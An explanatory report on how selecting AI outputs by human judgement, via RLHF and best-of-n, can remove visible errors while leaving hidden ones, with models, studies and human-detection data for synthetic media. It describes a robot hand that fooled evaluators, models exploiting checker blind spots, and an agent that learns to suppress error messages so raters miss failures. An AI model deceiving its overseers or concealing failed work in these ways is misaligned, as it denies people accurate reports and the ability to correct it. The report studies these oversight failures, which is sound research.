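# Selecting AI outputs by human judgement and its effect on detectable deception

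## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Developers of generative AI use human judgement to decide which outputs a system should produce. People compare or rate answers, and the developer keeps, rewards or trains towards the ones they approve. In this report, selection means this process, and a judge is a person whose verdict it uses. Judges overlook things, so when selection has continued until they no longer find a flaw, the flaw may be gone, or it may remain without the features that made people notice it.

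The standard example is a simulated robot hand from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI laboratories, were training programs on human feedback instead of a hand-written goal. A person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one. One robot's task was to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot fooled the evaluators by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

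The question is whether selection removed the fault or only the sign of it. Here it removed only the sign, because the hand still held nothing but the camera no longer showed the gap between hand and object. A cue is a feature, like that gap, that a judge uses to decide whether an output is fake or wrong. A wrong output is a visible error if it carries the judge's cues and a hidden error if it lacks them. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is actually associated with outputs being fake or wrong, whatever judges believe, and judges can rely on cues with low validity. The white lines gave the judges a new cue with high validity, which made a failed grasp visible again.

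OpenAI didn't report how often the hand did this, so the case shows only that it can happen. The same method also taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, and OpenAI thought the result more elegant than what its staff got from two hours of writing a reward function by hand. Viewers can tell from the screen whether the figure has done a backflip, whereas what looks like a grasp may be an effect of the camera angle.

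Deception here means output that produces a false belief, whether intended or not. The robot hand's output counts as deception even if its program contained no representation of a viewer.

### How RLHF and best-of-n select

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step method for training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly.

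The first step is to collect comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked contractors to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text, as a few earlier projects had done, and asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used comparisons to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

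The second step is to train a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings and then stands in for the raters. People cannot supply enough verdicts themselves: the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice and less than one hour of human time. The reward model gives each output a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices people made, according to the rule

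P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that a judge should prefer A about 73% of the time.

In the last step, optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that its outputs score higher. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the new model gives a text, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a chosen weight. Without a penalty of this kind, the model can drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the new outputs and repeat the process.

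Best-of-n selects outputs without training the model. It draws n outputs, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. A person can do the scoring, though Stiennon and colleagues used their reward model, with n from 8 to 512. They measured how far each method moved the distribution of outputs from the original model's. For best-of-n that distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and only 5.2 for n = 512. Their two final RLHF models had moved 14 and 18 on the same scale. RLHF can make a once rare output routine, which best-of-n cannot do because it only picks from what the model already produces fairly often.

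Errors can enter this chain at two places. The reward model may not match the judges' preferences, and the judges may be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues observed the first kind of failure by asking people to judge summaries. Labellers judged the summaries to be better after light optimisation but worse after heavy optimisation, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. The robot hand was a failure of the second kind, and asking the same people the same question again would not have exposed it.

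Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that an answer was random. Random mistakes make a reward model less precise, but when judges consistently make the same mistake, the model learns it as if it were a preference.

### Raters at work

How many errors judges miss depends partly on their working conditions. In RLHF the judges are usually called raters or labellers, and many of them work against a clock. Contractors in the 2017 experiments answered the average query in three to five seconds, which seems reasonable for such short clips. Text takes longer to check, and most of what the public knows about the time allowed comes from the workers. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a 2023 Bloomberg finding that raters of Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes for a response.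 *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a rater of Gemini, Bard's successor, said her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed American data workers, though such a survey may well over-represent people with a grievance. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time felt it was often too short for accuracy, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

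Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google's reply to the Guardian that human ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, the Gemini timer is evidence about evaluation and not about RLHF. But a company that releases whichever version got the better ratings is still selecting by those ratings.

Two raters comparing the same pair of outputs agree about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 72% among the labellers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project and 72.6% among those who produced InstructGPT's training data. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction-following, recorded 67% overall, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other about as often as their labellers did, at 73%. Their agreement ranged from about 80% on the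 easiest comparisons to 65% on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model. When they discussed the comparisons, it rose to about 95%. Taking the majority of three labels raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually paid for only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

Agreement is not accuracy, though. Everyone who watched the robot hand could have agreed that it was holding the object.

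Raters' access to sources varies even more than the time they have. The summary labellers had the original post, so they could catch an invented detail by reading it. Some Bard tasks came with source passages. HREF's annotators saw the instruction and the two responses, but not the answers that people had written for the same instructions. Android Authority reports that Gemini's raters at one time had directions to skip prompts that called for expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess, from the prompt alone, what a stranger had wanted. They also put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, so the selection criterion was not quite the one that Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about.

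Some of this has changed. In the Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), 科技迷M (2026) writes that training on ratings had made chatbots good at sounding clever but left them too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. AI companies have since paid professionals to write detailed grading criteria for work that has no such test. However, Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI still employs people to rate outputs, and that some of them had used AI to do the job. It is unclear whose judgement those AI-assisted ratings reflect.

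### False origin and false content

Much of the evidence on what people can detect concerns synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text from a generative model. This evidence does not apply directly to RLHF, because an output can be false in two separate ways.

When a generated face is presented as a photograph, the claim about its origin is false, and it stays false even if judges pick the most convincing of a hundred generated faces. Selection can remove visible flaws, such as a malformed ear. This improves the picture, but it also removes a cue that the picture was generated, which makes the false claim harder to detect.

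A wrong answer to a question has false content, which the model can repair by giving the right answer. When raters reject fewer answers after training, the model may have become more accurate, more convincing, or both, and we cannot tell which from the approval rate alone. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input. That looks like a real repair, and raters could check these answers against the supplied text. But raters also did the counting, so the figures leave out any made-up information they missed.

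Either kind of falsity can occur without the other. If a student submits a chatbot's essay as their own, every sentence may be true even though the claimed origin is false. An honestly labelled chatbot answer can still be wrong. The robot hand is an example of false content, since a real grasp was possible.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

To say that fakes have become harder to detect, one needs a measure that does not move merely because judges have grown more suspicious or more trusting. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of fake items that a judge calls fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the judge also calls fake. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between them:

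d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.253 for 60% and about −0.253 for 40%. A d′ of 0 means the judge labels fakes and real items as fake equally often. If a judge labels 60% of fakes and 40% of real items as fake, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51. On a set with equal numbers of each, that judge is right 60% of the time.

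| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on a balanced set | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.76 |
| Calls nearly everything fake | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Trusting | 40% | 22% | 59% | 0.52 |

The judge in the third row catches nine fakes in ten but cannot tell fakes from real items. A study that reported only the share of fakes caught would make this judge look excellent.

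The same arithmetic applies to false content, with "wrong" in place of "fake". Research on RLHF tends to report the wrong-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges approve, which is one minus the hit rate. Some papers call it the human false positive rate, because they count an approval as a "positive". In the table, the wrong-approval rate rises from 40% in the first row to 60% in the last while d′ barely changes, because the last judge is more willing to approve everything, including correct outputs. A rise in wrong approvals is therefore evidence of hidden errors only if one also knows how the approval rate for correct outputs changed.

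### Early statements of the worry

Stuart Armstrong put the argument in a very general form in 2014 with "siren worlds", possible futures that would pass any inspection people could make of them while concealing something terrible. They can arise without a malicious designer, because any inspection is far simpler than a whole world, and a wide enough search for worlds that pass will turn up some whose only merit is that they pass. Armstrong suggested searching less, since a siren is very unlikely among a thousand random candidates, though so is anything good. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly argues that training an AI against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Yudkowsky adds that raters' errors are regular, so whatever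 predicts their ratings best must predict the errors too.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, applied the argument to RLHF, using the robot hand as an illustration. Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive paying developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, and the rest fail silently. Wentworth grants that RLHF will probably fix some problems, but holds that it makes the rest far less visible, so that nobody knows there is anything left to fix. One commenter objected that this treats trial and error as either working or failing, when RLHF might fix enough problems for a middling case to succeed. Wentworth replied that ordinary commercial pressure would get the visible problems fixed anyway.

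Both sides of that exchange accept that selection repairs some errors and hides others, but they disagree about the proportions, which neither had measured. Wen and colleagues later measured them for two language models, one that answered questions and one that wrote programs, by testing how often people approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF.

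## What selection by an imperfect judge does to errors

Selection can remove most of a model's errors and still leave the judge unable to find the rest. Suppose, for example, that 50% of a model's outputs are correct, 45% are visible errors and 5% are hidden errors. A judge approves 90% of the correct outputs and 30% of the visible errors. The judge also approves 90% of the hidden errors, because they lack the cues the judge uses.

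In each round the developer keeps the outputs the judge approves and retrains the model to produce each type of output in the same proportion as among those kept. Each type's new share is its old share multiplied by its pass rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The first round gives 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45 for correct outputs, 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 for visible errors and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for hidden errors. Dividing each by their sum, 0.63, gives new shares of 71.4%, 21.4% and 7.1%.

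| Rounds | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Outputs approved | Hit rate on errors | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 63% | 64% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 71.4% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 77% | 55% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 85% | 40% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 89% | 16% | 0.29 |
| Limit | 90.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 90% | 10% | 0 |

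The share of outputs that are wrong falls from 50% to 9%. Over the same rounds, the judge's hit rate falls to 10%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so d′ falls to zero. At the start, 86% of the outputs the judge rejects are wrong. In the limit, only 9% are, the same as among the outputs it approves, so more judging of this kind doesn't reduce errors any further.

Selection nearly doubles hidden errors as a share of all outputs, but it does not make a good-looking output less trustworthy. Before selection, 55% of outputs carried no cue of error, and one in eleven of those was wrong. Selection removes outputs that look bad, so the error rate among those that look good stays at one in eleven.

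### Outputs that can never be correct

Synthetic media are all fake, so the calculation for them leaves out correct outputs. Before selection, 90% of the faces are visible fakes and 10% are hidden ones. After four rounds of selection at the same pass rates, 10% are visible fakes and 90% are hidden ones.

If the judge also sees real photographs and wrongly rejects 10% of them, the hit rate and d′ fall exactly as they do in the table. A fall in d′ therefore cannot show whether selection repaired anything. The answer is obvious in advance for generated faces, but for a language model someone has to count the errors by a method that does not rely on the judge.

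### Hidden errors that pass more often than correct answers

If the judge instead approves 95% of hidden errors and the other pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the ratio of hidden errors to correct outputs by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. The ratio starts at 1 to 10, so hidden errors outnumber correct outputs after about 43 rounds (log 10 / log 1.056).

Errors fall from 50% to 11.9% over the first five rounds, because visible errors disappear much faster than hidden ones spread. After that, the error rate rises. The approval rate rises in every round, even when the outputs get worse. In the limit, every output is wrong, and the judge would reject 5% of errors and 10% of correct outputs, a d′ of −0.36.

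Judges could plausibly prefer wrong answers to correct ones, because a wrong answer can take whatever form they like, while a correct one may have to be long, hedged or unwelcome. People already judge some synthetic media to be real more often than they do real media.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training against an unreliable checker as natural selection, in which kinds of answer that the checker approves more often than average become more common and the rest become rarer. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, with the checker's mistakes only slowing the process, but take over if J is negative. When the team trained a small language model to write Python using a checker whose verdicts they had randomly corrupted, accuracy rose when J was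 positive and fell when it was negative.

Their analysis assumes that all wrong answers pass equally often. In the three-type calculation, J shrinks because the wrong outputs that survive each round are the ones that pass more easily. It starts at 0.90 − 0.36 = 0.54, which would suggest that errors die out, but falls to zero in the original version and to −0.05 when hidden errors pass at 95%. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that pass rates may drift during training and that J shows only the direction of change at a given moment. A J measured on a model's first outputs is therefore a poor guide to where training will end.

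### Random lapses and fixed blind spots

The calculation also assumed that each visible error has a fresh 30% chance of approval in every round. Repeated selection then works well, because a visible error has less than a 1% chance of passing four rounds. Suppose instead that the judge makes the same mistakes every round, so that the same 30% of visible errors always pass and the same 10% of correct outputs always fail. The first round gives the same result as before, but later rounds change nothing. Errors stay at 28.6% because the visible errors that always pass are effectively hidden.

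Most of the evidence on this point comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or another model, rather than a person, checks each answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training down. In one experiment they describe, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

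Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted blind spots in a checker used to train two small language models on sums with several decimal terms. The checker was perfect except that it also approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working and got 64.3% of sums right, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and invent the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

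The difference depended largely on how common the rewarded habit was before training and whether answers that had it tended to be right. The checker's initial rate of wrong approvals explained much less. In another test, the checker wrongly approved answers slightly above or below the true sum. When Egashira and colleagues limited these errors to one side, the checker made fewer of them at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because the checker now rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

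These faults were artificial and the task was simple, but checkers with natural faults show a similar decline. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. That drop is close to the fall from 64% to 10% in the table, although it compares different models rather than one model before and after selection.

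### The equal-reward result for RLHF

RLHF does not throw outputs away, but it preserves the balance between correct outputs and hidden errors for much the same reason. For a single prompt, it maximises the average reward minus the penalty for leaving the starting model:

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where y is a possible output and π, π₀, r and β have the same meanings as before. The probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

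r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that keeps the total at one. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The comparison that matters here is between two outputs, a and b:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If two outputs have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and they keep their original ratio, whatever the value of β. A developer who weakens the penalty therefore makes visible errors rarer but does not change the odds that a good-looking answer is right. The three-type calculation is a special case, because when the reward is the logarithm of the pass rate, t rounds of selection give the same shares as RLHF with β = 1/t.

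Differences in reward have large effects when β is small. With β = 0.05, a reward lead of only 0.115 points is enough to take hidden errors from one-tenth as common as correct answers to equally common. Under the rule that converts scores into preferences, a lead of that size means judges would choose the hidden error in 53% of direct comparisons, a rate that few studies of raters could distinguish from an even split.

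Judges cannot reward two outputs differently if they can't tell them apart. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes this precise by grouping everything an evaluator might see into classes of items that the evaluator perceives identically. Any conclusion the evaluator draws from that perception must then be the same for every item in a class. On this account, a hidden error shares a class with some correct output. The classes depend on the evaluator, so an error hidden from a layperson may be visible to an expert.

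The reward model complicates this because it is also an evaluator. It may have learned from cases that raters could check, and so may give different scores to two answers that the raters could not tell apart, which could help or hurt. The formula also describes training that reaches its optimum, and real training runs may not.

### New answers and new disguises

So far, selection has only changed the proportions of what the model already produced. Rad and colleagues point out that a type of answer starting with a share of zero stays at zero. However, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and RLHF samples new outputs throughout training. Rewarding a rare success makes it more common and makes variations on it more likely to be sampled. What the model learns on one prompt can also carry over to others.

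Training can then turn a visible error into a correct answer or a hidden error, depending on which is easier to find. Suppose training eliminates all the visible errors in the example. If four in five become correct answers, the model ends with 86% correct outputs and 14% hidden errors. If only one in five does, it ends with 59% correct outputs and 41% hidden errors. Both hidden-error rates are higher than the 9.1% from selection alone, so an output that looks good is less reliable than before training. The rates rise because the starting model produced ten correct outputs for every hidden error, while training added at most four.

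There are usually many more wrong answers than right ones, which makes selection more likely to favour errors the judge can't detect. But these errors must avoid every cue the judge uses, and if the judge checks thoroughly, this can be as hard as getting the answer right. A backflip, for example, is difficult to fake in plain view. But it is easy to write a plausible reference to an article that doesn't exist, and a judge who has no way to look it up can't catch it.

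Averages can also mislead because difficulty varies from task to task. RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, so correct answers to easy questions don't reduce hidden errors on hard ones. Suppose easy and hard questions are equally common. On easy ones, the model starts with 95% correct outputs, 4% visible errors and 1% hidden errors. On hard ones, the figures are 5%, 86% and 9%. The averages are still 50%, 45% and 5%, but selection within each kind leaves hidden errors at 1% on easy questions and 64% on hard ones, or 33% overall.

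Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and treated a program as approved if it passed the original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which approved programs were wrong. Approved programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

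Accuracy has a limit because drawing outputs until one passes is a single round of selection, however many draws it takes. In the three-type example, accuracy would stop at 71.4%. Tasks that need many attempts also tend to be hard, and on hard tasks an output that passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized undetected bugs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models.

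Making a judge stricter helps only if it still approves correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical result that the achievable accuracy depends on how many correct answers a checker still approves when it approves almost no wrong ones. If hidden errors look exactly like correct answers, a stricter judge rejects both at the same rate.

### Distance from the starting model

The amount of selection matters as well as the judge's quality. For best-of-n, the earlier formula for distance from the starting model, log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from ranking all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of n draws has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. This derivation assumes no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. *Information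 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it with similar bounds for other measures of distance.

Hidden errors produce ties, so the true distance can be far below the bound. If a judge approves a fixed 63% of outputs and cannot rank them further, best-of-n never moves more than log(1/0.63) = 0.46 from the starting model, while the formula for the bound gives 5.2 at n = 512. Best-of-n also cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before, whereas RLHF has no such fixed cap. A hidden error that appears once in 10,000 outputs can therefore make up at most 1% of a best-of-100 system's answers.

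Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the distance grows. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a large reward model from the InstructGPT project played the part of the human. They called its scores gold scores. Smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of its comparisons, and the team then selected outputs by the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold score. With d as the square root of the distance, and a and b as constants that they fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

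best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

Both curves rise and then fall. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, it returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b for best-of-n, which delays the decline. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

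*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In those experiments, correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The effect of more comparison data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect.

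The gold model stood in for the human judge, so the falling curves show that the reward model no longer matched its judge. They do not show that optimising for human approval eventually backfires, although they are often taken as evidence of this. An answer that fooled both models would have scored as a success. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example. Fresh comparisons, which they estimate should raise the final gold score, would not help with errors that the judges themselves miss.

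### Extreme ratings

Gao and colleagues also considered the simplest kind of rating error, in which a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with equal spread, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. Selection then never lowers true quality, so this kind of noise alone cannot explain the falling curves.

The result changes if the rating error is occasionally enormous. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed error a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, and therefore no better than it.

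The proof works by making a few outputs that are scored far too highly slightly more common. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, a model that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs raises its average score by about 15 points, at a distance of only 0.15. A model that scores above a million in one of every 100,000 outputs raises its average by the same amount, at a distance of 0.0003. The penalty is small because almost every output is the same as before.

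Selecting by a threshold fails in the same way. If the judge's score is quality plus a heavy-tailed error, a very high score is most likely due to one huge error. So as the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it falls back to the average of all outputs. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the selected outputs.

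Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models and found that the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for overrated text and found some, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have moved the model a distance of 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. This is fairly reassuring about heavy tails in those two models, but less so about RLHF in general, because the favourable theorem also requires error to be independent of quality, which they think is false in practice.

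They show how much that assumption matters with an example. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. Ratings are exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and the rest have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The ratings are right on average at every level of quality and have no heavy tails, but as the threshold rises, mediocre outputs with lucky ratings crowd out the excellent ones, and average quality returns to where it began. Strong selection favours the outputs that judges rate least reliably, so there is good reason to expect hidden errors near the top of any ranking.

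### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened, like the people watching the robot hand. A rater forms a belief about what happened from what they observe, then rates it by the value they expect it to have. If the same events always produce the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

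Suppose no behaviour both is the best and looks best to raters. Lang and colleagues proved that the trained behaviour must then have at least one of two faults when compared with the best behaviour. The first is deceptive inflation, where raters overestimate the trained behaviour more and it looks better to them. The second is overjustification, where raters underestimate the trained behaviour less but it performs worse.

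In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows no error, and the rater must guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, using invented values, that not trying is worth 0, an open failure −5 and a concealed failure −6. A rater who puts the probability of concealment at p values such a log at −6p, which is better than −5 unless p is above 83%. So the agent learns to hide its errors even from a fairly suspicious rater. In the team's simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them honestly exactly where their theory predicted.

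Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, so the rater suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to fill the log with detail the rater would prefer not to read.

Lang and colleagues proved that modelling the raters' limited view can fail to correct for it, even if the developer knows exactly how raters form their beliefs, because different goals can lead to identical ratings. For example, a successful installation looks the same with or without the suppressing command, so the developer can't tell from the ratings how much the rater would mind the command. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a corrected method found it three times, one of which the researchers attributed to luck.

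A perfectly rational rater who knew how the agent behaves would give feedback that is right on average, even without seeing anything. But raters are unlikely to know this, and training keeps changing the agent's behavior. A rater's belief about silent logs may be accurate for the first version of an agent but far too generous after the agent has learned to produce them.

### What the evidence has to supply

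The error rate after selection depends first on how often the model produces hidden errors. If the model in the original example had produced 1% hidden errors instead of 5%, with correct outputs still at 50%, hidden errors would have made up 2% of the selected outputs. At 20%, they would have made up 29%. To measure the model's rate of hidden errors, researchers need an answer key or some other check that the judges did not have. They need such a check for each kind of task, because hard questions may account for most of the hidden errors.

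How often hidden errors pass the judge, compared with correct outputs, also matters. A difference too small to notice in one round can still decide the outcome of a long training run.

The last quantity is how hard it is for training to reach a correct answer compared with a convincing wrong one. Nobody can determine this from a model in advance, but it affects the accuracy of answers that several independent judges all approve. If that accuracy is about the same before and after training, selection has mostly changed how often the model gives answers it could already produce. If it rises, training reached correct answers faster than convincing wrong ones. If it falls, either training reached convincing wrong answers faster or judges preferred those the model could already produce.

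## How well people detect synthetic images, voices, video and text

Most people do slightly better than chance when they judge whether a picture, voice or video is real, including when the pictures come from the newest generators. Results vary considerably, partly because researchers measure detection in different ways.

### How researchers measure detection

The usual design shows one item at a time and asks whether it is real or fake. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real footage and half came from generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Viewers were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66. The team also calculated the response criterion,

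c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2,

which is positive when people lean towards answering "real" and negative when they lean towards "fake". Here it was 0.02, or almost no leaning, so accuracy alone gives a fair picture. In many other studies it doesn't.

Forced choice largely avoids the problem. People see a real item and a fake one together and say which is fake, so they cannot call everything real. Comparing the two also makes the task easier. In the standard model, an unbiased judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2) on single items and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs, where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion. A d′ of 0.66 gives 63% on single items and 68% on pairs. In Joe Youngblood's *Study*, a survey of 4,016 Americans on Youngblood's own website, respondents picked the AI image out of two. About 80% got it right for a SpaceX Starship launch, which corresponds to 72%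 on single pictures. The pair was easy because every generator Youngblood tried had drawn the rocket wrongly.

Researchers can also measure how long people need to look at an image to tell whether it is fake. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) uses a method from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. An image appears, at first for half a second, followed by four flashes of visual noise that wipe out any afterimage. The viewer answers "real" or "fake" and learns whether that was right. Right answers shorten the display time and wrong answers lengthen it, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Over 150 images, the display time should settle around the point where the viewer is right 75% of the time. Each viewer did this three times. The score is the average of the most common display time in each run, and a higher score means the fakes are more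 convincing.

The steps must be unequal for this to work. If each right answer takes off 10 milliseconds and each wrong answer adds 30, the two balance when three answers in four are right. (Zhou and colleagues print the two sizes the other way round, probably by mistake.)

Zhou and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. On small pictures of celebrities' faces, the best model, StyleGAN, scored 439 milliseconds and ProGAN 364, while two weaker models scored the minimum of 100. The researchers then gave other viewers unlimited time with 50 real and 50 fake images per model. The error rates were 50.7% for StyleGAN, 40.3% for ProGAN, and 10.0% and 3.8% for the other two. This version produced the same ranking for about $60 a model instead of $360, and it separated the two weakest models, which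 the timed version could not.

The two StyleGAN scores are hard to reconcile, because viewers who are wrong half the time with no time limit should not reach 75% accuracy after 439 milliseconds. Feedback after each timed answer may have taught viewers what to look for. It is safer to use the millisecond scores to rank generators than to estimate how long a person needs to spot a fake image.

### The pooled evidence

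The largest synthesis, *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), combined 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants, including 67 measurements of accuracy.

| Medium | Accuracy results | Average accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
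| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, and Diel and colleagues conclude that people detect fakes at chance level. But the overall interval fits a true average of 61% as well as it fits one of 50%. Audio has the highest average, but its interval is the widest, which is unsurprising with only eight results.

The interval also describes an average across studies that used very different fakes. If people were right 70% of the time in two large studies and 50% of the time in two others, the average would be 60%, and a standard 95% interval would run from about 42% to 78%. That interval would include 50% even though people in two of the studies clearly did better than chance. It would be wide because the studies disagree, so testing more people in each would not narrow it.

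Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which was above chance. Diel and colleagues describe a figure half a percentage point lower as chance.

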